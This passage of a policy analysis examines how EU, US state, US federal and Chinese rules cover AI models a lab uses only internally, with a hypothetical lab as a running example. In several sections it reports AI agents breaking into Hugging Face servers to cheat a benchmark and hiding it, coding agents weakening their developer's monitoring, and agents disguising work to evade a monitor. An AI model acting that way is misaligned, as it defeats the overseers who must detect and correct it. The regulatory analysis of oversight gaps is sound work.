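The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers can meet their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, as PPC Land reported. The Code can't extend the Act's scope, so its safety and security chapter is relevant to an internal model only if the Act already covers that model.

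If it does, signatories have substantial duties under the Code. They have to evaluate their models for the ability to automate AI research, because the chapter names it as a source of systemic risk. Measure 1.2 requires a signatory to assess risks throughout a model's life, and to repeat evaluations when it substantially changes the computing power behind the model or what the model has access to. Under Measure 4.2, it may continue to develop, release or *use* a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The example lab might therefore have to withdraw its agents from their work.

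But the signatory makes that judgement itself, using risk levels it sets under Measure 4.1. Kwon and Casper warn that a company could treat its own offices as a lower-risk environment that needs weaker safeguards. The company also decides when a change is large enough to require an updated report. If it gave its agents one new tool every week, it could call each addition immaterial, and after six months the agents could do far more than the ones it had assessed.

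The most informative document under the Code is the Model Report, which contains detailed evaluation results and describes what the model can do. A signatory must submit one when it places a model on the market. For models that stay internal, Kwon and Casper find that the AI Office would mainly receive the company's Safety and Security Framework, a high-level description of its procedures. The dispute over Recital 97 therefore affects what the AI Office receives. If integration counts as market placement, the lab must submit a Model Report when its Dublin engineers start using the agents, but otherwise the AI Office may never receive one.

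It could still learn a little from reports on other models. Measure 7.1 requires a Model Report to describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Under Measure 7.3, the report must also outline how the company intends to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. If the lab released a successor to its unreleased model in Europe, the successor's report would have to mention any plan to improve it with the unreleased model, but wouldn't have to include the unreleased model's test results.

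Incident reporting is less closely tied to release. According to Kwon and Casper, signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life, even if they never release it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives a deadline of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that doesn't yet have all the facts must report what it knows. It must also include relevant patterns, such as near misses, from its monitoring after the model is placed on the market. OpenAI's missed warnings in May and June were near misses of a sort, but its prototype never reached the market.

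*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report on the Hugging Face breach but may not require one for future incidents. One of the two models involved was already on sale, and the other was a prototype. If that second model had carried out the attack alone, OpenAI and the AI Office would have had to decide whether the Act covered prototypes like it.

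### The AI Office since August 2026

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply (EUbusiness). The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model and order a provider to correct problems. The Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

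The breach at Hugging Face happened less than a month earlier. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post. Herbosch and Bastians write that OpenAI also disclosed the breach to the AI Office.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mätzler saw a clear change from the previous year's cooperative supervision. Huxiu reported that more than 30 providers received requests. Those with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes a separate set of questions about copyright.

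In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a summit in Dublin that the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

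The AI Office can ask questions without settling that dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in Europe, so it can examine their security and monitoring as providers of those models. The Office would need a firmer legal theory to fine OpenAI for its handling of the prototype, and Virkkunen's public remarks didn't commit the Commission to one.

The AI Office can demand access to a model only if it knows that the model exists. In August it opened a complaints tool for the public and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, but neither group is likely to encounter a model that a lab uses only in-house. It also opened a confidential reporting tool for people who work with providers. A report from one of the Dublin engineers might be the AI Office's best chance of learning about an unreleased model like the example lab's.

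## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Laws in California and New York explicitly mention internal use, so their text makes clear that they can cover a model that a lab never releases. Large labs must publicly explain how they manage the risks of using their own models internally, and must regularly send the state confidential summaries. But the labs decide much of what the summaries contain, and labs below a revenue threshold don't have to send any.

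### Two laws with one definition of "deploy"

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and signed them on 27 March 2026.

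The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the first version and copies much of SB 53 word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, a date also given in the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Some guides still describe the old version. For instance, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says New York's law sets a minimum training cost of $100 million, which the final text doesn't contain.

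Both laws apply to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties fall only on *large* frontier developers, which also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving an outside tester access to an internal model therefore doesn't count as deploying it.

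Under both laws, a lab must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses, and a large lab must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Both laws define deployment as requiring a third party, so a lab that uses a model only in-house does not have to publish a report on it. This is the kind of in-house exemption described in Section 1.

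### What a large lab owes for internal use

The duties for internal use depend on the term "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, defines the term to cover risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so a model can pose one without being released. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

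Section 22757.12(a) of California's law requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how the developer manages catastrophic risk. Under paragraph (10), the framework must cover risks from the internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Under paragraph (4), it must describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Under paragraph (7), it must also cover the protection of unreleased model weights, including from insiders.

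New York has the same requirements in section 1421(1), paragraphs (j), (d) and (g), except that the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A regulator in New York might therefore find it slightly easier to reject a vague framework.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it finds in a deployed system. The law doesn't require this for internal models either, but a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. A lab whose framework promised to withdraw any internal model that failed a certain test would have to do so, or change the framework and publish its reasons within 30 days. The risk of a penalty might lead cautious labs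 to promise less.

Section 22757.12(d) contains the most important duty for a model that stays in-house. It requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. New York's section 1422(2) sets the same default, but a new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any other schedule.

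California accepts the summaries through a confidential online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Both states exempt the summaries from public-records requests and restrict which officials can read them. This addresses the concern about trade secrets while keeping the reporting requirement, but the public learns about an unreleased model only if the lab chooses to describe it, the lab's framework commits it to do so, or somebody leaks the information. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made more information public, but late amendments removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

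### Critical safety incidents

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report a "critical safety incident". California allows 15 days from discovery (section 22757.13(c)). New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has (section 1422(3)). Both states require disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Both states' reporting forms must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

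The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model count only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The only category that doesn't require harm is deception, where a model tricks its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

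The Hugging Face breach would not have counted as a loss of control under SB 53, because it injured nobody. It might have counted as deception, since the agents reportedly tried to hide what they had done. The exclusion for evaluations probably wouldn't have helped OpenAI, because its benchmark tested hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could still have argued that breaking into one company's servers to cheat on a test didn't materially increase the risk of a billion-dollar disaster.

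The case of the two OpenAI coding agents that weakened the company's monitoring is closer to ordinary internal use. If they did so openly, for example while rewriting code that a person had asked them to improve, they arguably used no deceptive technique. The state might then have no right to a report, although a regulator would want to know about the incident.

### Registration, whistleblowers and Illinois

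California has no register of frontier developers. In New York, section 1428 requires a large developer to have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, so the duty can start during training, before anyone has used the model. A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day. The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years. It doesn't have to list any models, but the state will at least know which large labs exist, information the SEC lacked about family offices.

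The RAISE Act covers only models that a lab develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A lab could take an unreleased model outside the law by keeping its staff and servers in other states. Closing its Dublin office might similarly take a model outside the EU's law. SB 53 has no similar clause, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California.

SB 53 gives employees more protection. Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer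 an anonymous internal reporting channel.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the amendments also removed contractors, some of whom use a lab's models with safeguards off. An engineer without those responsibilities who notices a problem while working with agents every day isn't covered either, but can still rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's final text contains no whistleblower protection, although earlier drafts did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

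Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026) reported that its lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same basic definition of "deploy", the same list of internal-use duties, a 72-hour deadline for incidents and California's definition of a covered employee. Registration starts on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't need a framework until 2028.

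From 2028, Illinois will also require an annual audit by an independent third party. The audit covers everything in section 10 of the Act, including the framework's treatment of internal use and the quarterly summaries. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the lab publishes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the lab can't make payment depend on the result. To protect its secrets, the lab may require the auditor to work on its premises and copy nothing.

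Such an audit would let an outsider see the evidence behind a summary. But the auditor checks whether the lab has complied with the Act and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. A lab could pass by carefully following a weak framework, just as Knight Capital's compliance review confirmed that its existing controls worked. The state also receives only a redacted version of the auditor's report. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

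### Where the duties run out

The duties on internal use apply only to large frontier developers, so a lab with no customers may escape them altogether. Money from investors doesn't count toward the revenue threshold, so the example lab, if it sells nothing, could spend billions of dollars on an unreleased model without owing a framework or a summary. It would have to report incidents, but it wouldn't face either state's main penalties for failing to do so, because those apply only to large developers. Although the laws were written to cover internal use, they contain the kind of threshold that used to exempt family offices. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed threshold, based on research spending, would cover such a lab.

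A lab that meets the revenue threshold still has a lot of discretion, because none of the three laws defines "extensively". A lab might decide that 50 engineers are a trial, or that a thousand agents directed by one team are a single use. The word affects only when the lab reviews its assessments and safeguards, since the duty to manage risks from internal use applies however extensive the use is. But the review is the only step that the laws tie to the decision to start using a model, and they don't set a standard that the model has to meet.

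The lab also decides when a change to a model is "substantial". Its framework must explain how it decides, which lets outsiders criticise its approach. For an internal model the decision may not matter, because a substantial modification requires only a new transparency report, and only if the lab deploys the modified version. A lab could give its agents internet access, or permission to launch training runs, without being legally required to tell the state at the time.

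The state ultimately receives a summary that the lab wrote. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand the underlying test results or inspect the lab. Even an accurate summary can omit important information. For example, the public version of Anthropic's August report didn't show how close the company's private estimate was to a doubling of research speed.

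New York's law offers a partial remedy. Section 1429 lets the state's new office write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so the office could perhaps ask for test results or for notice when a lab starts using a new model.

The compute threshold leaves another gap. The laws count the operations used in a model's original training run and in any later training of the same model. If the example lab had built its successor by training its first model further, the first model's 2 × 10^26 operations would count toward the successor's total, and the successor would be a frontier model. But the lab trained the successor from scratch with 8 × 10^25 operations, so it falls below the threshold, however much the agents contributed to its design. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, but only the legislature can change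 them.

### Three months at the example lab

Suppose the example lab earned $600 million last year from an older model and has an office in New York. It sends California and New York a summary at the end of March 2027 and starts using its unreleased model a few days later.

| Date in 2027 | What happens at the lab | What the two states learn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April | One team starts work with the model and its agents. The lab doesn't consider this extensive use. | Nothing |
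| 26 April | The lab reviews its risk assessment and gives all its researchers access. | Nothing |
| 10 May | The agents get permission to launch training runs. The lab considers this a minor change. | Nothing |
| 20 May | Staff discover that agents disguised some of their work to get past a monitor. | New York gets a report by 23 May and California by 4 June, but only if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk |
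| 15 June | Researchers switch to the successor, trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. | Nothing |
| 30 June | The lab sends its quarterly summaries. | Both states learn how the lab assessed the first model |

If the lab decides that the deception in May wasn't serious enough to report, it may comply with both laws throughout without the states learning of the model until 86 days after the team began using it. By then the researchers have moved on to the successor, which the lab doesn't have to mention in the summary.

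A three-month interval is also longer than the two-month average lead that METR estimated for internal models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* reports that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If a lab starts using a model just after it files a summary, the public could have the model before the state receives a summary that covers it.

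### The first year in California

The guide by Maheshwari and colleagues, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), offers labs a single standard for internal-use reports that would satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. Whenever a lab starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report arguing that this use is safe. The standard lists indicators for combinations of three risk factors and two kinds of threat, one of which is insiders. Most of the information about insiders would go only to regulators.

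If the example lab followed the standard, it would write its first report in April and another for the successor in June, because the standard depends on capability and risk, not training compute. The lab would still decide what counted as substantially more capable. The standard is voluntary, but New York's office could borrow from it when writing its rules.

The public can't see the summaries that labs sent during 2026. California's first official report on incidents isn't due until January 2027, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, and doesn't have to cover the summaries. The best public evidence is what labs chose to publish. Anthropic's August risk report described its unreleased Model 2, although SB 53 itself requires no public report on a model that a lab hasn't deployed.

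Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The late amendments lowered the cap from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI alleges escapes that would support a failure-to-report claim under SB 53 only if they met the law's narrow definition of an incident.

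SB 53 makes companies produce evidence about the risks of frontier models, which legislators can use to write better rules later. Its defenders don't claim that it makes the models safe. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led by Scott Singer, defends the law as an attempt to ease a dilemma for legislators. Rules written too early may entrench the wrong policy, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm. The idea of requiring evidence first goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report whose recommendations the statute cites. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

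This is a good defence of not setting safety standards in 2025, when few people could have said what the standards should be. It is a weaker defence of the summaries, because a law meant to gather evidence should presumably gather the test results too. Ziosi and colleagues say the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but Americans for Responsible Innovation find no mechanism for this in SB 53. On internal use, the law's text supports the critics. The state can punish a false statement, but it would mostly depend on a whistleblower or an accident to discover one.

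The Carnegie report treats SB 53 as a first step. It recommends that California improve its ability to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also warns that early decisions, such as which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks must be, will shape the state's approach for years.

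On 18 September, Governor Newsom, alarmed by incidents involving rogue AI, ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the vetoed SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order also sped up two new laws on AI auditors. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither law requires a lab to undergo an audit.

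The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training and development as well as deployment. Labs would have to report more kinds of incidents, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These duties would no longer begin only when a model is released, and independent testers could check what labs now only summarise.

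The state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the announcement describes as a model designing its own successor "without human input". Read literally, that description wouldn't cover the example lab, because its engineers still direct the agents. A lab could avoid the cap by having one employee approve each design, so a statute would need to specify how much human involvement exempts a lab.

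The recommendations still need legislation. California bills usually take effect the following January, according to Moses, and an earlier start generally requires a two-thirds vote.

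## Rules triggered by release: US federal policy and China

Laws in California, New York and Illinois mention internal use. The US federal government has no equivalent statute, and its main policy on frontier models concerns the weeks before a release. China's main rules on generative AI apply only to services for the public. Developers may therefore have few duties for an unreleased model in either country. In June 2026, however, the US Commerce Department briefly used export controls to restrict which Anthropic employees could use two of the company's models.

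### The executive order and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It told federal agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. If a model crosses a threshold, the director of the National Security Agency designates it a "covered frontier model". The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which a lab could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", meaning outside organisations that get early access.

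The order doesn't mention internal use. A lab can ask the government to assess a model still "under development", so a model can be a covered frontier model before anyone outside the lab has used it. But the access period is counted back from a planned release, and the example lab doesn't plan one. Even if the lab decided to release the model after using it internally for a year, the government might see it only in the month before release.

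An advantage of the designation over a compute threshold is that it depends on what a model can do, so it could cover the lab's more efficient successor. However, the test measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

The full terms of the framework are secret. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies agreed to it at a White House meeting in early August, and that the administration did not plan to publish it. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish it, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The framework might contain terms on internal use, but the order didn't tell the agencies to include any.

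It is also debatable how voluntary the framework is. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the president couldn't lawfully have created one without statutory authority. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now approves releases in practice. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It launched the model broadly only after the administration reportedly approved the release in July.

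This pressure applies to releases, so a lab can avoid it by keeping a model in-house. That gives labs a small incentive to do so, in addition to the commercial ones.

Another part of the order applies whether or not a lab has released its model. It tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking law generally requires that a person acted knowingly or intentionally, which would be hard to prove against a lab whose agents had escaped from a test.

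### The Risk Evaluation Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), the Hawley–Blumenthal bill before the Senate (see Section 1), would go further by requiring labs to cooperate. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, with classified tests for behaviour such as scheming and loss of control.

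Section 4(a) would require developers to take part in the programme and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. This duty could apply before training begins, because the bill counts taking steps to begin a training run as developing a system. As Section 1 explained, the prohibition on non-compliant deployment in section 4(b) doesn't cover a system that stays in the developer's custody. If the example lab refused to join the programme and kept its model on its own computers, it would not break that prohibition.

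A lab that refused to take part would owe a fine even if it released nothing. Section 4(c) of the bill sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for violating either 4(a) or 4(b), which comes to at least $365 million a year. Kwon and Casper overlook this section when they describe the bill as having no enforcement mechanism for systems that a company uses only internally. A lab that spends billions of dollars on research might be willing to pay the minimum, and the bill wouldn't let the government order it to stop using the model.

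The lab could also argue that the bill doesn't cover it. The duties apply to systems developed "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and the lab might say that its model is only for research. Kwon and Casper think internal research automation is arguably covered. The lab's argument would be weaker if it planned to sell the successor across the country.

Even for released models, the bill's "prohibition" is milder than it sounds, because a developer has to take part in the tests but doesn't have to pass them. The programme could recommend ways to contain a dangerous system, and within 360 days the energy secretary would have to propose a plan for permanent oversight to Congress. Until Congress acted on that proposal, a lab that had cooperated fully could legally release a model that had done badly in the tests, or keep using it internally.

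### Knowing whom to ask

Kwon and Casper identify a deeper, circular problem. To establish that the bill covers the example lab, the energy secretary would need to know how much computing power the lab had used for training, but the secretary can demand that information only from a lab the bill covers. The lab could therefore break section 4(a) for years, and the government might find out only from a whistleblower or an eventual release.

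This problem is most serious for an unknown lab. The secretary already knows that the bill would cover the companies behind the best-known frontier models, and could ask each of them for a list of every system above the threshold, although a company might dispute that the list met the bill's requirement of being "necessary to carry out the program". For a lab with no products, the secretary would have to rely on other clues, such as a cloud provider's records.

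Requiring labs to register avoids this circular problem because they have to identify themselves first. New York's RAISE Act requires labs to register but doesn't require them to register individual models. A federal bill from July 2026 would require both registration and regular reports on internal use.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress. Like the state laws, it defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but its most important duties name internal use separately, so the definition does not exempt internal use from them. The extent of a developer's duties depends on its revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

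| Developer | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties that cover internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report critical safety incidents; obey emergency orders |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also register, publish a safety framework, have an annual audit and send quarterly summaries of internal-use risks |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed outside organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

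The outside organisation would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months. It would also have to report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, for instance because a model had gained new capabilities. The seven-day deadline suits internal models, which can change a great deal between scheduled reports. Unlike an auditor under the Illinois law, the organisation would judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

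The bill's definition of an incident is broader than California's. It includes loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have counted. The developer would have had 72 hours to report it after learning enough to reasonably believe an incident had occurred.

Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply to just one kind of use, such as letting agents launch training runs. It would normally cover any model made by modifying the original's weights, so a lab couldn't escape the order by training the same model a little further.

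The revenue thresholds leave a familiar gap. If the example lab sold nothing, it would have to report incidents and obey emergency orders, but it wouldn't have to register or send summaries, however much it spent. If it earned $600 million a year and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development, it would count as large but still wouldn't need the outside assessment, which might be the most useful check on its internal model. Because the bill is partly about internal use, thresholds based on spending alone would be better.

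Supporters quoted in *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, call the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal so far. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment singled out its potential to give "actual insight" into labs' internal deployments. Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the bill but expected it to be hard to pass. It was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

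### Other proposals in Congress

The summer's incidents also increased interest in the Senate. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The same month, Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*) relayed a Reuters report on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

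If the final version of that draft let the government block only releases, and also replaced the states' rules on internal use, the government could end up knowing less about unreleased models than it does now. The power to block would be more useful if it extended to internal use, as it does in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act.

Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles in October, which include a federal role in testing. A testing requirement could also miss internal models unless it specified when the tests had to happen. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for more examination of models "before they are deployed, both internally and externally". This probably means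 testing before internal use as well as before release, but it could also mean that both the lab and outsiders should examine the model, so a statute would need clearer wording.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Congress is also considering, would let the government intervene when a model resists a shutdown or hides a capability from its monitors. These triggers depend on a model's behaviour, so they could suit models used internally. But according to The Next Web, the bill would cover firms that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, so it might not cover a lab that sells nothing.

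### China's Interim Measures

China has regulated generative AI since August 2023, when its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect. Article 2 applies them to anyone who uses generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. It expressly excludes companies, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such services to the public there.

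This exclusion fits the Measures' main purpose of controlling what the public sees. Providers must keep illegal content out of their services and handle users' complaints. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. A model that only engineers use is unlikely to spread banned content to the public.

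If the example lab were in Shanghai, it would qualify for the exclusion without having to notify anyone or stay below a size limit. It might keep the exclusion even if it supplied the model to a few chosen companies, by arguing that they weren't "the public". The American common-carrier test has the same weakness.

Later Chinese rules on public AI services have not closed this gap. The rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, repeat the exclusion. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks but creates no specific duty to report an internal model.

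Other Chinese laws do cover some internal activity. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to secure the networks they run, including those that only their staff use. Ethics rules from 2023 require some companies to review sensitive research before it starts. For certain projects, such as highly autonomous decision systems for safety-critical settings, the authorities must also arrange a second review by outside experts. The ethics rules come closer to covering the Shanghai lab's work because they apply to research itself. However, the lab could argue that the list of projects requiring outside review doesn't include agents that write code and run experiments.

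A general AI law could set safety standards for training and internal use, but it would close the gap only if it didn't repeat the exclusion for organisations that don't serve the public.

### Export controls and a lab's own employees

US export law can apply without a customer or a sale. If a company in Texas shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer on its staff, the law treats this as an export to India, even though nothing has left the building. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the regulations call showing the technology to the employee a "release".

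On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter applying this idea to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, and disabled the models for all users worldwide.

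In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, certain trusted partners and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but left the requirement for Fable 5 in place. The Commerce Department then withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Both models were available again on 1 July.

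For two weeks, the order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Mythos 5 unless the company obtained a licence. The restriction on Fable 5 lasted a few days longer. The order didn't require a licence for American employees. It restricted a lab's internal use of its own models more directly than anything in the June executive order or the Risk Evaluation Act, although the warning that prompted it was about released models.

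The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that using software remotely isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not have that power yet. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog adds that a model's future answers don't exist yet, and the department's position has been that "potential access" to technology isn't a release. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order, but the withdrawal may mean no court ever decides the question.

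The deemed-export theory might work better against internal use than against use by customers, because some employees can see a model's weights, source code and training methods, while customers see only its answers. The government would still need to place that technology under export controls. A Biden-era rule would have done so for the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration abandoned it in 2025.

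If the example lab received a similar order, a French engineer would need a licence to use the unreleased model, while an American colleague could give it a thousand tasks a day without one. Foreign safety researchers would also lose access, including any checking the model for dangerous behaviour. The agents aren't foreign persons, so they could keep designing the successor under American supervision. The order wouldn't require the lab to test the model or tell the government about the model's capabilities.

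## Waiting periods and embedded evaluators

Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would make a lab wait before it uses a new model to build a better one. Unlike an export order, this would restrict what the lab's agents work on, whoever directs them. Outsiders can't see what a lab does with its own model, so someone inside the lab would also have to check that it follows the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let some evaluators in.

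### Amodei's principles and the 60 to 90 days

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the first calls to slow AI down, in 2023, made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He had changed his mind by September 2026, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that broke into Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

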